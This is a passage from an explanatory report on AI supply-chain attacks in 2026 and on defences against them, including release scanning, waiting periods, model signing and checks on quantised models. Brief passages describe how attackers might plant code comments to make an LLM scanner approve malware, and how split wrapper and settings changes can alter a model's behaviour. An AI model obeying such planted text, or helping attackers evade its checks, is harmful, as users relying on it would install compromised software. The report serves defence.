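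Three days later, on 27 March, TeamPCP published two malicious versions of Telnyx, a package for building voice agents. A typing error stopped the first from working. Help Net Security's *TeamPCP strikes again* (2026) reports that researchers at Endor Labs believed the group had found Telnyx's publishing token among the credentials stolen through LiteLLM. PyPI quarantined Telnyx automatically after reports from people it trusted to be accurate, but the first report took 1 hour 45 minutes to arrive, and the total exposure was 3 hours 42 minutes.

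### Tensorlake, LiteLLM again, and Microsoft

Researchers detected an autumn attack more quickly. On 8 October an attacker published version 0.5.144 of the JavaScript package for Tensorlake, a service that runs AI agents and the code they write in isolated environments. Researchers detected it about 11 minutes later, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026). The package contained a script that npm ran before installing it. Tensorlake's isolation did not protect developers, because they install the package on their own machines and build servers.

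The malware could also monitor a stolen GitHub token and, under some conditions, wipe the victim's home directory if someone revoked the token. It is therefore safer to disconnect the infected machine before revoking its tokens.

On 21 October attackers compromised LiteLLM a second time. Since March the project had adopted trusted publishing, signed its container images and limited releases to an account tied to one laptop in its office. But in May someone had put a configuration file containing a master key in a public repository. The team noticed and marked the key for revocation, but nobody revoked it. The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026) summarises the project's analysis of what followed. On 10 October the attackers used the key to get a GitHub token belonging to the organisation's owner, and then obtained the tokens of two engineers. The team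 had just relaxed the laptop rule to let any engineer start a release if a second engineer approved it. The attackers started a release with one engineer's token and approved it with the other's.

LiteLLM (2026) says its own pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious version, 1.107.0. Several security companies spotted it within six minutes, according to TecnoAndroid's *LiteLLM compromesso* (2026), but it stayed on PyPI for about an hour and 40 minutes. The security company Wiz put the number of downloads at roughly 49,000.

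On 17 November, an attacker published version 1.26.1 of the Python package for Agent Framework, Microsoft's open-source toolkit for building AI agents, with a startup file that stole credentials. The package has close to 200,000 downloads a month. TechRadar's *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked* (2026) reports that PyPI quarantined the version after 31 minutes. Two minutes later the attacker uploaded 1.26.2, which PyPI removed after about eight minutes. The quarantine had blocked only the first version, so the attacker could still publish. Nobody has publicly explained how the attacker gained that ability.

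Both versions loaded the genuine core of Microsoft's framework, so agents built with it kept working while the malware ran. In the second version, the attacker restored a Microsoft file that the first had altered and moved the startup line into a new file named like a diagnostic tool. Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft’s official Python agent framework* (2026) notes that this made the change harder to spot. Microsoft took the repository offline while it investigated and had not reopened it by the end of November, according to ETN's *Microsoftin Python-paketista tehtiin Troijan hevonen*.

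| Release | Who noticed | Time to detection | Time to quarantine or removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, March | Callum McMahon, after his machine froze | 1 h 19 min to PyPI's first report | 2 h 32 min |
| Telnyx 4.87.1 and 4.87.2, March | Reporters trusted by PyPI | 1 h 45 min to PyPI's first report | 3 h 42 min |
| Tensorlake 0.5.144, October | Security researchers | About 11 min | Shortly after detection |
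| LiteLLM 1.107.0, October | Several security companies | Within 6 min | About 1 h 40 min |
| agent-framework 1.26.1, November | Disputed | At most 31 min | 31 min |
| agent-framework 1.26.2, November | Disputed | At most about 8 min | About 8 min |

TechRadar credits PyPI with spotting the agent-framework attack. Help Net Security credits the security companies StepSecurity, OX Security and Socket. IT-Administrator's *Microsoft-Paket auf PyPI stiehlt Zugangsdaten* names another group, OpenSourceMalware. Several of them may have found it independently.

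I would not read the table as proof that detection has improved in general. It covers attacks on well-known packages that attracted attention, and it cannot include malicious releases that nobody has found. Techzine's *Malicious Python package poses new supply chain threat* (2026) describes a slower case from April, in which a malicious version of elementary-data, a tool for monitoring data and machine-learning systems, stayed up for about 12 hours. The second LiteLLM attack was the quickest to detect but one of the slower ones to remove. If the six-minute figure is right, more than 90% of that release's time on PyPI came after someone had recognised it as malicious.

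### Signs that a release is not genuine

A missing attestation is one sign of tampering, as in the second round of malicious Ultralytics releases, but only if earlier releases had one. LiteLLM and Telnyx adopted trusted publishing only after the March attacks, so their earlier releases gave users no reason to expect one.

By October LiteLLM had a pipeline that signed its releases, and the attacker used it. The attack was still visible in the container image's build record, which, according to Help Net Security, listed the source as `Berri-AI/litellm` instead of the real repository, `BerriAI/litellm`. A person skimming the record could easily miss the extra hyphen, but a program that checked for an exact match would have rejected the image.

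For projects without attestations, a user can check whether the new version has a matching tag or release in the source repository. LiteLLM's and Telnyx's March releases had neither. In May an attacker uploaded three malicious versions of durabletask, another official Microsoft package, within 35 minutes, and StepSecurity found no tags, releases or pipeline runs for any of them. All three came from a genuine Microsoft publishing account. SANS Internet Storm Center (2026) notes that a release can be illegitimate even when the account that published it is genuine.

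This check will raise some false alarms, because some projects tag a release hours after uploading it and others do not use tags. It can also miss attacks, because an attacker who controls the repository can create a tag. In October LiteLLM had an official tag for 1.107.0, but the code under it was clean, so looking for a tag would not have caught the tampering. Comparing the package with the tagged code would have revealed three extra files. LiteLLM had made this comparison after the March attack for 20 earlier Python releases, and every one matched its source.

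New startup files and installation scripts are another useful sign, because few ordinary updates add them. A program can compare the files in the old and new versions and flag any new `.pth` file or any new script that npm will run during installation. This check would have flagged LiteLLM 1.82.8, LiteLLM 1.107.0, Tensorlake and both versions of agent-framework. It would have missed LiteLLM 1.82.7 and Telnyx, whose malicious code was in ordinary source files and ran when an application loaded them. The check has to run without starting Python in the affected environment, since even running pip to look up the installed version would trigger a startup file.

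Malware that steals credentials must send them somewhere. A build machine normally connects to only a few addresses, such as the code repository and the package registries, so a connection to any other address should trigger an alert. The March LiteLLM malware contacted `models.litellm.cloud`, and the agent-framework malware sent its data to webhook.site, a public service for testing web requests. If the machine can connect only to approved addresses, the attempt fails and leaves a record. This works poorly on a developer's laptop, which connects to hundreds of sites a day. Attackers can also send data through an approved address such as GitHub, which few build machines can block. When the Trivy malware could not reach its own server, it looked for a GitHub token and uploaded the stolen data to a new public repository in the victim's account.

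### How Elastic's tool compares versions

A person who knows Python can often recognise malware by reading what changed between two versions, but nobody can read every update to every popular package. On Friday 27 March, Joe Desimone of the security company Elastic spent an afternoon building a tool that gives this reading to a language model. Desimone (2026), in *How we caught the Axios supply chain attack*, describes six steps:

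1. The tool checks the update feeds of PyPI and npm for new releases.
2. It keeps only the releases of the 15,000 most downloaded packages.
3. It downloads the new version and the previous one as files, without installing them, so no code from either can run.
4. It compares the two and writes the differences into a text report.
5. It sends the report to a language model and asks whether the changes are malicious.
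6. If the model's verdict is "malicious", the tool posts an alert to Desimone's chat channel.

The model's instructions list warning signs such as scrambled code, unexpected network connections, data hidden inside other files and misuse of installation scripts. The model can read the report but cannot change any files. Desimone chose a fast, cheap model because the tool had to assess dozens of releases an hour. He ran it all on his laptop.

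Desimone tested the tool on Telnyx the day he built it. The attackers had added 74 lines to one Telnyx file, including code that fetched more malware hidden inside an audio file. The model classified the changes as malicious. But this was weak evidence that the tool would work elsewhere, because Desimone had used the same Telnyx comparison to write the model's instructions.

On the Monday night, the tool flagged version 0.30.4 of Axios, a JavaScript package for making web requests and one of the most widely used on npm. An attacker had taken over a maintainer's account and published two malicious versions. Both added a new dependency, `plain-crypto-js`, whose installation script fetched the malware. Axios's own files contained no malicious code. Desimone had written the instructions around a very different attack, so this catch is better evidence of what the model can do.

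When Desimone contacted his colleagues, they were already responding to alerts from Elastic's other defences about a company machine that had installed the package. They did not yet know how the machine had become infected, and the version comparison showed them how.

He then tried to alert people outside, but his email to npm's security address bounced and npm's reporting page returned an error. He opened an issue on the Axios repository and, after seeing that another researcher had posted about the compromise, published everything he had. Axios's maintainers soon removed the packages.

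The method has clear gaps. Comparing text reveals little about compiled code, such as the malware in the October version of LiteLLM, although the report would have shown that version's new startup files. An attacker can spread a change over several releases so that each difference looks harmless, or add code comments meant to make the model classify the change as safe. A package with about 12,000 downloads a week, like Tensorlake's, could also easily fall outside a list of the 15,000 most popular.

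### Why false alarms matter

Desimone's tool gave no false alarms over its first weekend, which he found strange. He had instructed the model to report only high-confidence cases, and he warned that the sample was small. The usefulness of such a tool depends heavily on its false-alarm rate because malicious releases are so rare.

Suppose a registry receives 10,000 releases a day, one of them malicious. A detector always catches the malicious one, and it wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones:

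| | Malicious | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1 | 10 |
| Not flagged | 0 | 9,989 |

The detector is right about 99.9% of the harmless releases, but only one in 11 of its alarms is real. If a malicious release came every ten days instead of every day, reviewers would see about 100 false alarms for each true one. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would reduce that to ten.

One weekend without false alarms is too little evidence to establish a rate that low. If the tool assessed 30 releases an hour for three days, it assessed 2,160 releases. A detector with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% has about one chance in nine of raising no false alarms on that many harmless releases (0.999^2160 ≈ 0.12). Desimone's result is therefore consistent with both a very good detector and the one in the table.

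The tolerable number of false alarms depends on what happens after an alarm. Examining 11 alarms at 15 minutes each takes a person under three hours, which a security team can manage. If the registry automatically quarantines every flagged package, it will block ten legitimate projects a day, including some releases with urgent security fixes. PyPI's automatic quarantine avoids part of this problem by giving more weight to trusted reporters.

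Requiring two signs of tampering before flagging a release can also reduce false alarms. If two checks each wrongly flag 1% of harmless releases and their mistakes are unrelated, only 0.01% of harmless releases will fail both. In practice the mistakes are often related, since a project that moves to a new build system may lose its attestations and gain an installation script in the same release. Requiring two signs also misses attacks that show only one. LiteLLM 1.82.7 had no matching tag but also no startup file, so a rule requiring both signs would have missed it.

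### Waiting before installing

A minimum release age, like the one OpenAI was introducing when the TanStack attack reached it, gives these checks time to work. In uv, a popular Python installer, setting one takes two lines:

```
[tool.uv]
exclude-newer = "P3D"
```

"P3D" means three days. If the shoe retailer had built its refund agent at noon on 24 March with this setting, the installer would have skipped both malicious versions of LiteLLM and installed an older one. A three-day wait would also have been long enough to avoid every other release in the table, as well as the elementary-data release, which was available for 12 hours.

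A lockfile that also records hashes protects the retailer between updates, but when a developer updates it, the newest release can still be malicious. The two measures work well together.

Some update tools, including GitHub's Dependabot, skip the waiting period by default for updates that fix a known vulnerability. PyPI recommends running a vulnerability scanner alongside the waiting period so users know when they need to skip the wait.

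A more serious problem is that waiting protects users only if someone else looks at the release first. McMahon found the LiteLLM malware because he had installed it. If every user had waited three days, his machine would have frozen on 27 March instead, just as everyone else's waiting period ended. The protection therefore weakens as more people adopt it.

This is a strong argument against relying on victims to discover malware, but it applies less to scanners. Elastic's tool downloads packages without installing them and can read a release within minutes, even if nobody is using it. If everyone waited, scanners would still have three days to find malware, and there would be fewer victims in the meantime. I think waiting is worthwhile as long as somebody pays for the scanning.

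Attackers can respond by waiting too. If malware does nothing for its first week, it won't freeze a machine or open a strange network connection until after the three days are over. Someone would have to find it by reading the code. That is fairly likely for a popular package, but many of the obscure packages that an AI system depends on may have no one reading their code.

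## Signing model files: the OpenSSF specification and NVIDIA's catalogue

A scanner can search a new version of a software package for malicious lines, but nobody can search model weights this way. Someone who downloads a model therefore needs another way to tell whether it changed on the way, usually a signature from the publisher. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has standardised how to sign a model, and NVIDIA signs every model it publishes in its own catalogue. A signature reveals changes made after signing, but only if someone checks it.

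### From a folder of files to one signature

A model usually arrives as a folder. Besides the weights, which may fill several files, it contains settings, a chat template and a tokeniser, which turns text into the numbers the model reads. If the publisher signed only the weights, an attacker could change everything else and the signature would still be valid. Signing each file separately would still let an attacker combine files from two releases without invalidating any signature.

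The OpenSSF Model Signing specification, or OMS, treats the folder as a unit. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a format that works like this:

1. The publisher's software hashes every file in the folder.
2. It lists the files and their hashes in a manifest.
3. It signs the whole manifest.
4. The publisher releases the manifest and signature together in a small separate file, and leaves the model as it was.
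5. The user's software checks the signature, hashes the files that arrived and compares the new list with the signed one.

The Sigstore project, which runs the signing service that PyPI packages use, maintains a free tool for all five steps. According to Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the tool checks the signature before it hashes the files. The format can also hold notes about the model, which OpenSSF plans to use for details such as the hardware and the sources of the training data.

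### A three-file model with three changes

Suppose the shoe retailer signs a refund model that consists of three files. Before the folder reaches the server, an intruder replaces the chat template, deletes the tokeniser and adds a script. The server then has these two lists to compare (the hashes are invented):

```
                       signed       recomputed
model.safetensors      9b1e...      9b1e...
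tokenizer.json         47c0...      (missing)
chat_template.jinja    d35a...      e802...
helper.py              (none)       61fd...
```

Any one of the three changes makes verification fail. Renaming a file does too, because the manifest pairs each hash with a file path. If the intruder edits the manifest to match the new files, its signature no longer verifies.

Early versions of the tool gave little explanation when a check failed. According to Sigstore's *Releases*, version 1.1.0 added details of the mismatch to the error message, along with an option, `--ignore_unsigned_files`, that makes the tool ignore files not listed in the manifest. The option helps someone who keeps notes in the model folder, but with it on, `helper.py` would no longer cause a failure. An extra file can matter as much as an altered one, because some software runs scripts or reads settings that it finds beside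 the weights.

The signer can also leave files out of the signature. Sigstore's *model_signing.hashing*, the documentation for the hashing step, gives a README file as an example, and the tool skips Git's own files by default. Since version 1.1.0, the signature has recorded which files the signer skipped, and the user's copy of the tool can skip them automatically. If a careless publisher excluded the chat template, an attacker could rewrite it and verification would still succeed. Users should therefore check which files the signature covers as well as whether it verifies.

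The checking software can also be wrong. Version 1.0.1 fixed a bug in which the command-line tool detected a bad signature but still printed that verification had passed and returned a success code. An automated pipeline that relied on that code would have deployed the model. Teams can easily catch this kind of bug by occasionally giving the verifier an altered model and confirming that the pipeline stops.

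### Stored keys, certificates and short-lived identities

An intruder who changes the template can write a new manifest and sign it with a key of their own. The result is a perfectly valid signature from the wrong person. For this reason, Sigstore's tool has a default method for signing but none for verifying, and the user has to specify whose signature to accept. There are three main ways to do so:

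| | Stored key | Certificate | Sigstore identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the signer must protect | A private key | A private key | A login or build workflow |
| What the user needs in advance | The matching public key | The certificate of an authority they trust | The signer's identity and login provider |
| Public record of each signing | None by default | None by default | An entry in a transparency log |

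Signing with a stored key is the simplest method and needs no outside service. But a thief who copies the key can sign models until every user has stopped accepting it, and the owner may never find out. Sigstore's tool also works with hardware devices that hold the key and make it much harder to copy.

A certificate is a signed document that links a public key to an organisation or person. The retailer could run its own certificate authority and give each team a separate key. Its servers would need only the authority's certificate, so the retailer could replace one team's key without reconfiguring every server.

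With Sigstore, the signer logs in through Google, GitHub or Microsoft and receives a short-lived certificate, so there is no long-lived key to steal. IBM signs some of its Granite models this way and, in *Signature verification*, instructs users to check for the identity `Granite.Preview@ibm.com`. Automated builds can sign too, and on GitHub a build's identity consists of the repository, the workflow file and the branch. These are much like the provenance fields that a careful TanStack user would have checked.

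Sigstore advises signers to watch the log for entries under their own identity. A company can also run a private Sigstore service, and outsiders may then have no log to watch.

### NVIDIA's catalogue

NVIDIA distributes models and other AI software through a catalogue called NGC. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed all the models it publishes there since March 2025, which it says made NGC the first major model hub to offer signatures. The signing began before version 1.0 of the signing tool, which HiddenLayer, a security company that helped develop the specification, dates to the beginning of April. OpenSSF announced the specification in June.

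NVIDIA signs each version after training, optimisation and packaging, just before publication. A signed model has a badge on its page. To verify the model, a user downloads it with its signature and NVIDIA's public certificate, then runs the OpenSSF tool. The tool is a Python package, so NVIDIA recommends checking its hash when installing it. This is sensible because the attackers behind the March 2026 LiteLLM releases got their token through a security scanner.

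One of NVIDIA's illustrations shows a "Signed" badge on Meta's Llama 3.1. NVIDIA's signature on the 131-gigabyte download shows that NVIDIA published those files. If someone had altered the model after Meta released it but before NVIDIA signed it, the signature would still be valid. To rule this out, users need a signature or hash from Meta, which they can check directly only against files that NVIDIA has not converted.

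The instructions also direct the user to download the certificate from the catalogue's own web service. An attacker who controlled that service could replace the model, the signature and the certificate together, and a first-time user would still see "Verification succeeded." A hash published beside its file has the same weakness. A user who had kept the certificate from an earlier download, or got it through a separate channel, would notice the substitution.

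### Few programs check signatures by default

NVIDIA also sells NIM, a set of ready-made servers for running models. NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* explains that NIM automatically checks the checksums (hashes) of the files it downloads, but users must verify the signature separately. The automatic check will detect a damaged download. It can also detect tampering, but only if the attacker can't change the expected checksums.

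*Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) attributes successful attacks on datasets and models to the lack of any authenticity check in existing machine-learning systems. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* introduces an add-on that provides such a check for Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many servers. A company has to install the add-on and specify which signers it trusts.

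Neither NVIDIA nor OpenSSF says what share of models on public hubs is signed, but it is probably small. IBM says its signatures are for "security-conscious users" and for collecting feedback, which suggests it does not expect most users to check them.

Programs can't reject every unsigned model while most models are unsigned, and publishers have little reason to sign while programs ignore signatures. The retailer can avoid this problem by examining an unsigned model once, signing the folder with its own key and having its servers reject anything not signed with that key. The signature will reveal any tampering after the examination, but not before it.

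Google recommends verifying a model when someone uploads it to a hub, when someone selects it for an application, and when someone uses it as the starting point for further training. The retailer's first check is the one before further training, because it fine-tunes a model that another company made. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the resulting model needs a new signature, as does a file converted to lower precision.

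### How long hashing takes

Hashing is the slowest part of both signing and verifying, and takes time proportional to the model's size. Gan and Ghodsi measured up to 26 seconds to hash GPT2-XL, an old model with 1.6 billion parameters. If each parameter takes four bytes, the model is about 6.4 gigabytes, so they hashed roughly 0.25 gigabytes a second. At that rate, the 131-gigabyte Llama download would take about nine minutes. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) gives a consistent estimate of several minutes for a typical 100-gigabyte model.

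Nine minutes is tolerable for a server that loads a model once a month, but much harder to accept for a service that starts new servers whenever traffic rises, because customers would wait while each new server hashed its copy. Spoczynski and Melara add that a company may need to verify dozens of model variants a day, which can take hours of computing time.

The standard tool normally hashes each file as a whole, but it can reduce the wait by splitting large files into one-gigabyte pieces and hashing several at once. A machine with 16 processor cores might then finish the Llama model in a little over half a minute, if its disk could supply the data fast enough. Splitting also makes the manifest longer, with about 130 hashes for a model of that size.

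Gan and Ghodsi's system, Sentry, moves the hashing to the graphics processor (GPU), where the weights have to go anyway. Each step of an ordinary hash depends on the previous one, so thousands of GPU cores cannot share the work. Sentry therefore uses two methods that can run in parallel.

One is a Merkle tree. The software cuts the data into blocks and hashes each block separately. It then hashes the results in pairs, and the results of those in pairs, until one hash remains:

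```
blocks:        A       B       C       D
hashes:       h(A)    h(B)    h(C)    h(D)
pairs:         h(h(A),h(B))    h(h(C),h(D))
final hash:            h(of both pairs)
```

The final hash changes if any block changes. After a legitimate edit to block A, the software needs to recompute only the three hashes above it. With about a million blocks, it would recompute 21 hashes instead of about two million. This saves work when fine-tuning changes only part of a model.

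The other is a lattice hash, which adds up the hashes of the blocks:

H = h(M₁) + h(M₂) + … + h(Mₖ) (mod q)

Here M₁ to Mₖ are the blocks, h is the hash of one block, and "mod q" means keeping only the remainder after division by q. Suppose q is 100 and three blocks have the hashes 37, 85 and 60. They add up to 182, so H is 82. If the second block changes and its hash becomes 12, the software subtracts 85 from H and adds 12, which gives 9. Adding 37, 12 and 60 from scratch gives 109, which also leaves 9. A real lattice hash uses long lists of numbers, because with numbers this small an attacker could easily find other blocks whose hashes give 82. Each block's hash also depends on its position, because otherwise an attacker could reorder the blocks without changing the total.

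Addition gives the same result in any order, so the GPU can process blocks as they arrive. Sentry can also check datasets. For these, it stores a hash with each data point, because a training run may shuffle together data from several sources. Gan and Ghodsi report speeds up to 269 times those of a CPU-based system for models and up to 180 times for datasets, but these are best cases and most users should expect less.

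Spoczynski and Melara of Intel Labs propose a similar system that also uses Merkle trees and is meant to run on GPUs from different manufacturers. They write that it cuts signing time from minutes to seconds. They also claim less than a millisecond per gigabyte, which I find hard to believe as a general figure. The paper gives GPU memory speeds as one terabyte a second or more. At one terabyte a second, reading a gigabyte takes a millisecond, before any hashing.

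### The gap between the disk and the GPU

Speed is not the only reason to hash on the GPU. Consider a server that verifies a model and then loads it:

```
12:00  The server hashes the file on disk. It matches.
12:01  An intruder replaces the file.
12:02  The server loads the new file into the GPU's memory.
```

The check was correct at noon, but a different model now answers customers. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use gap. It can last far longer than two minutes. If a company verifies a model at download and then starts servers from the same disk for six months, the gap lasts six months. An employee with access to the disk could tamper with the model during that time, and Gan and Ghodsi cite the case of an intern who sabotaged models inside ByteDance.

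Sentry narrows the gap by hashing the weights once they are in the GPU's memory, so a file swapped at 12:01 would fail the check at 12:02. This also works with newer systems that send data from storage directly to the GPU. Checking that data on the CPU would mean diverting it from the direct path, which would lose much of the speed advantage.

Sentry protects against tampering until the model is loaded. If an intruder later changes the weights in GPU memory, only another hash will reveal it. The server could repeat the hash every few minutes, which fast GPU hashing makes more practical. Files that never reach the GPU, such as the chat template, still need a separate check.

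Both systems also depend on the machine that does the checking. An intruder who fully controls the server can make its software report success without hashing anything. Spoczynski and Melara want to solve this with special hardware. Intel's TDX technology isolates a virtual machine from the rest of the server and can produce signed evidence of what is running inside it. An extension, TDX Connect, is meant to bring the GPU into the protected area. Their comparison lists hardware attestation and tamper-proof verification as future features of their system.

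A customer who uses a model over the internet can't check any of this, because the files and the GPU belong to someone else. Sharif suggests signing every answer together with the model version and configuration that produced it, in an individual proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force that has no official standing there. Customers could then detect changes made to an answer in transit. But the operator's server would sign the answers, so an intruder who controlled it could label another model's output with the approved version's name.

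### Bad models, stolen identities and old versions

Maruseac and colleagues write that successful verification confirms a model as "untampered and authentic". But verification only rules out changes made after signing, as the SolarWinds attack showed for ordinary software. Google says explicitly that the guarantee holds if nobody has compromised the training infrastructure.

Signing earlier would narrow this gap. Google suggests signing during training, whereas NVIDIA signs at the end, so its signature would also cover any change made during optimisation or packaging. Provenance can provide some evidence about those steps. In *OMS model signature and other attestations*, ralphbean, a contributor to the signing project, lists SLSA provenance as a separate attestation from the model signature, so a user who wants provenance has to ask for it as well as the signature.

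The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2026) accepts that signers may lie. Users decide whether they trust a signer, then check the signature, before believing the claims attached to it. If a claim proves false, they can trust that signer less in future. This gives publishers a reason to be honest and helps investigators find other models from the same source. However, it doesn't protect users who installed the first bad model, and it works only if somebody discovers the problem.

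An attacker can sign a model with a stolen identity just as with a stolen key. If the retailer signs through an employee's Google account, anyone who gets into that account can sign a model for the refund agent. If it signs through a GitHub workflow, code running inside the workflow may be able to do the same, as happened with TanStack's packages. Requiring signatures from two people helps unless one intruder gets into both accounts, as in the second LiteLLM attack.

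An attacker may not need to steal anything to get a bad model accepted, because an old model's signature stays valid after the model is withdrawn. Suppose the retailer withdrew last year's refund model because customers could talk it into paying false claims. If an intruder puts the old folder and its signature back on the server, the folder will pass the check, because the verify command takes the folder, the signature and the signer's identity, but no version number. The retailer can prevent this by recording the hash of the manifest it has approved and accepting only that one.

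Separate signatures also don't show that an adapter belongs with a particular base model, but signing both in a single manifest does. Spoczynski and Melara point out that some systems combine models, adapters and prompts at runtime, and that current attestation systems cannot efficiently cover such combinations.

### Signing the weights or the whole bundle

Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) show in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* why the files around the weights need signatures too. They studied wrappers (the code that places a user's message in a prompt and processes the model's reply) and the settings files that wrappers read. In tests on fifteen open and closed models, the researchers changed what users saw without altering the weights, the training data or the system prompt.

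The researchers compared changes confined to one file with a change split between two. A change made entirely in the wrapper or the settings was fairly easy to find by inspecting that file. When they split the change, each file looked harmless alone, and the change took effect only when the right pair ran together. A scanner that examines files one at a time can miss a split change, so a reviewer has to consider how the files interact.

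The split version of the attack needed a secret key while the system was running, and neither file contained the key. An attacker who only uploaded the files could not activate the change on a stranger's server. Someone would also have to place the key in that server's settings, which usually requires access to the deployment.

A signature that covers only the weights stays valid when someone edits only the wrapper or settings. If the signature covers the whole bundle, any later edit to those files makes verification fail, and the user does not have to understand how the two files interact. But in the scenario that Arif and colleagues describe, a malicious developer uploads an altered copy that looks like an official release. That developer could sign the entire copy under their own name, and only users who require the original publisher's signature would reject it.

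If the retailer verifies the bundle only on download, the check will miss any later edit an employee makes to the wrapper on the server. Arif and colleagues propose software that checks the wrapper while the system runs and records its behaviour. A simpler measure is to verify the bundle each time the server starts. Wrappers and settings are small, so rechecking them takes almost no time, even when rehashing the weights would take minutes.

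OMS can cover all these files, but Sigstore's tool signs only the files in the folder it is given. A wrapper is often kept in the application's repository, not with the weights. The retailer would have to put the weights, template, wrapper and settings in one release folder and sign that folder. Even then, the signature would not cover the system prompt and the $100 refund limit if they stayed in a configuration store.

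## Quantised models: checking a converted file against its signed source

The developer of an open model may sign its weights, but many people who run the model on their own computers use a smaller file that someone else made from those weights. The conversion changes almost every byte, so nobody can check the developer's signature against the smaller file. To confirm that the file came from the signed weights, someone has to repeat the conversion and see whether it produces the same file. In 2026 two researchers in Taiwan examined whether outsiders could do this for the most popular converted models. None of the 198 repositories in their sample recorded everything an outsider would need, but the researchers reproduced several files exactly.

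### How quantisation works

Developers usually release a model's weights as 16-bit (two-byte) numbers, so seven billion weights fill 14 gigabytes. Quantisation replaces these numbers with shorter codes. At 4 bits each, the same weights fill 3.5 gigabytes, which fits in an ordinary laptop's memory. Ferrara (2026), in *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship*, writes that almost every large language model with a broad audience is quantised. People who run models at home mostly use GGUF files, the format of the free program llama.cpp.

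A 4-bit code has only 16 possible values. To make the most of them, the converter divides the weights into small blocks and gives each block its own scale. Suppose a block contains four weights and the codes run from −8 to 7. The converter divides each weight by the scale and rounds to the nearest whole number:

```
original weights      0.120   -0.496    0.330    0.700
divided by 0.101      1.19    -4.91     3.27     6.93
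stored codes          1       -5        3        7
multiplied back       0.101   -0.505    0.303    0.707
```

The file stores the four codes and the scale, and the software that runs the model multiplies each code by the scale to recover the approximate weights. Real GGUF formats are more complex. Many group the weights into superblocks of 256, and some store both a scale and a minimum for each block.

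In many of these formats, the converter tries several scales and keeps the one that gives the smallest sum of squared differences between the original and recovered weights (0.00122 in this block). Some publishers first run the model on sample text to learn which weights matter most, and save the result in a file called an importance matrix. The converter then counts errors in the important weights more heavily when it compares scales.

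### Why signing the converted file is not enough

Suppose the shoe retailer downloads a 4-bit model from a stranger's page on Hugging Face, the largest public model hub. The developer signed the original weights, the stranger signed the 4-bit file, and both signatures verify. The stranger could still have altered some weights during the conversion and then signed the result. The second signature shows who published the 4-bit file, but neither signature shows that the file is an unaltered conversion of the developer's weights.

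The developer's safety tests don't establish that a converted file is safe either, because an evaluation holds only for the file tested. Ferrara ran several open models at different precisions and found that the quantised versions still refused harmful requests and passed multiple-choice tests for bias. However, a judge model found unprompted stereotypes in about a quarter of their open-ended answers. He is less certain that heavier compression makes this worse, so his result is stronger evidence that standard tests miss bias than that quantisation damages models.

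To link a converted file to its source, someone has to know everything that went into the conversion. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, write the converted file Q as the output of a function:

Q = T(W, θ, C, M; E)

- W is the full-precision model.
- θ is the recipe, which sets the format of each tensor (one of the tables of numbers that make up a model).
- C is the calibration input, usually an importance matrix.
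- M is everything apart from the weights, such as the tokeniser and chat template.
- E is the environment: the version of the converter, the compiler that built it, the type of processor and the settings for floating-point arithmetic.

If these inputs fully determine the output, two honest people who use them will get files with the same hash, so a different hash means that someone changed something. If an input is missing, a different hash may only mean that the second person guessed it wrong.

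None of the signing and attestation specifications that the two researchers examined requires publishers to record all of this. For instance, a signature over a whole folder covers any importance matrix in it, but doesn't establish that the publisher used that matrix to make the model in the same folder.

### What 198 popular repositories recorded

In August 2026 Liu and Tsai selected the 200 GGUF repositories with the most downloads on Hugging Face over the previous 30 days. Two contained no GGUF weights, which left 198 from 61 publishers. They chose one file from each repository, preferring a common 4-bit format called Q4_K_M, and downloaded only its header, the first 8 to 16 megabytes, where GGUF files keep their descriptive information.

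They then checked whether an outsider could obtain the full-precision model and the calibration input, and whether the publisher had recorded the converter's version and the environment. A repository counted as verifiable only if it met all four conditions, and none did.

That result was partly inevitable. The GGUF format has no standard field for the converter's version or the conversion environment, so no header could have met the last two conditions. The researchers therefore also searched all 198 model cards, the descriptions that accompany models on the hub. Nineteen cards named the llama.cpp release, and 18 of those came from two publishers who use a standard template. No card gave the compiler, the processor type or the floating-point setting used for the conversion.

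Liu and Tsai also had AI agents read 12 of the cards and try to disprove the "not verifiable" label. The agents failed on all 12, but this is weak support for the label because they had seen it beforehand. The search of all the cards is better evidence because it did not depend on a model's judgement.

The materials were easier to find than the records. For 148 of the 198 repositories, an outsider could get full-precision weights and any calibration input that the publisher had disclosed. This is an upper limit, because the researchers accepted weights from whatever base model the repository named, and those would be the wrong starting point if the publisher had fine-tuned the model before converting it. When they required the repository itself to contain a full-precision GGUF file, the number fell to 111.

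So the score of 0 out of 198 measures what publishers write down. It doesn't show that anyone tampered with the files or that they can't be reproduced. The study did not establish that the environment matters for 44 of them, whose formats may not use the scale search at all. Even without a record, an outsider can try likely settings until the hashes match. A match is good evidence, because a wrong guess would almost never produce the right hash by luck. Liu and Tsai found matches for at least three of the 198 files this way and did not try most of the others.

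### Reproducing seven files out of eight

For a practical trial, the researchers chose four repositories from one publisher, bartowski, who states which llama.cpp release was used and shares both the full-precision models and the importance matrices. They tried to re-derive a 4-bit and an 8-bit file from each. Using only the information in the model cards, they reproduced one of the eight files.

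Most of the failures came from the recipe. The label Q4_K_M suggests a single format, but bartowski had kept some tensors of the newer models at 32-bit precision and stored others in 5-, 6- or 8-bit formats. The converter's standard Q4_K_M option makes different choices. The released file's header lists the format of every tensor, so the researchers copied the list and ran the conversion again. The table shows how many tensors matched exactly:

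| File | Model card only, x86 | With recipe, x86 | With recipe and changed compiler setting, ARM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, 4-bit | 260 of 335 | 335 | 335 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, 4-bit | 260 of 335 | 335 | 335 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, 4-bit | 341 of 441 | 441 | 441 |
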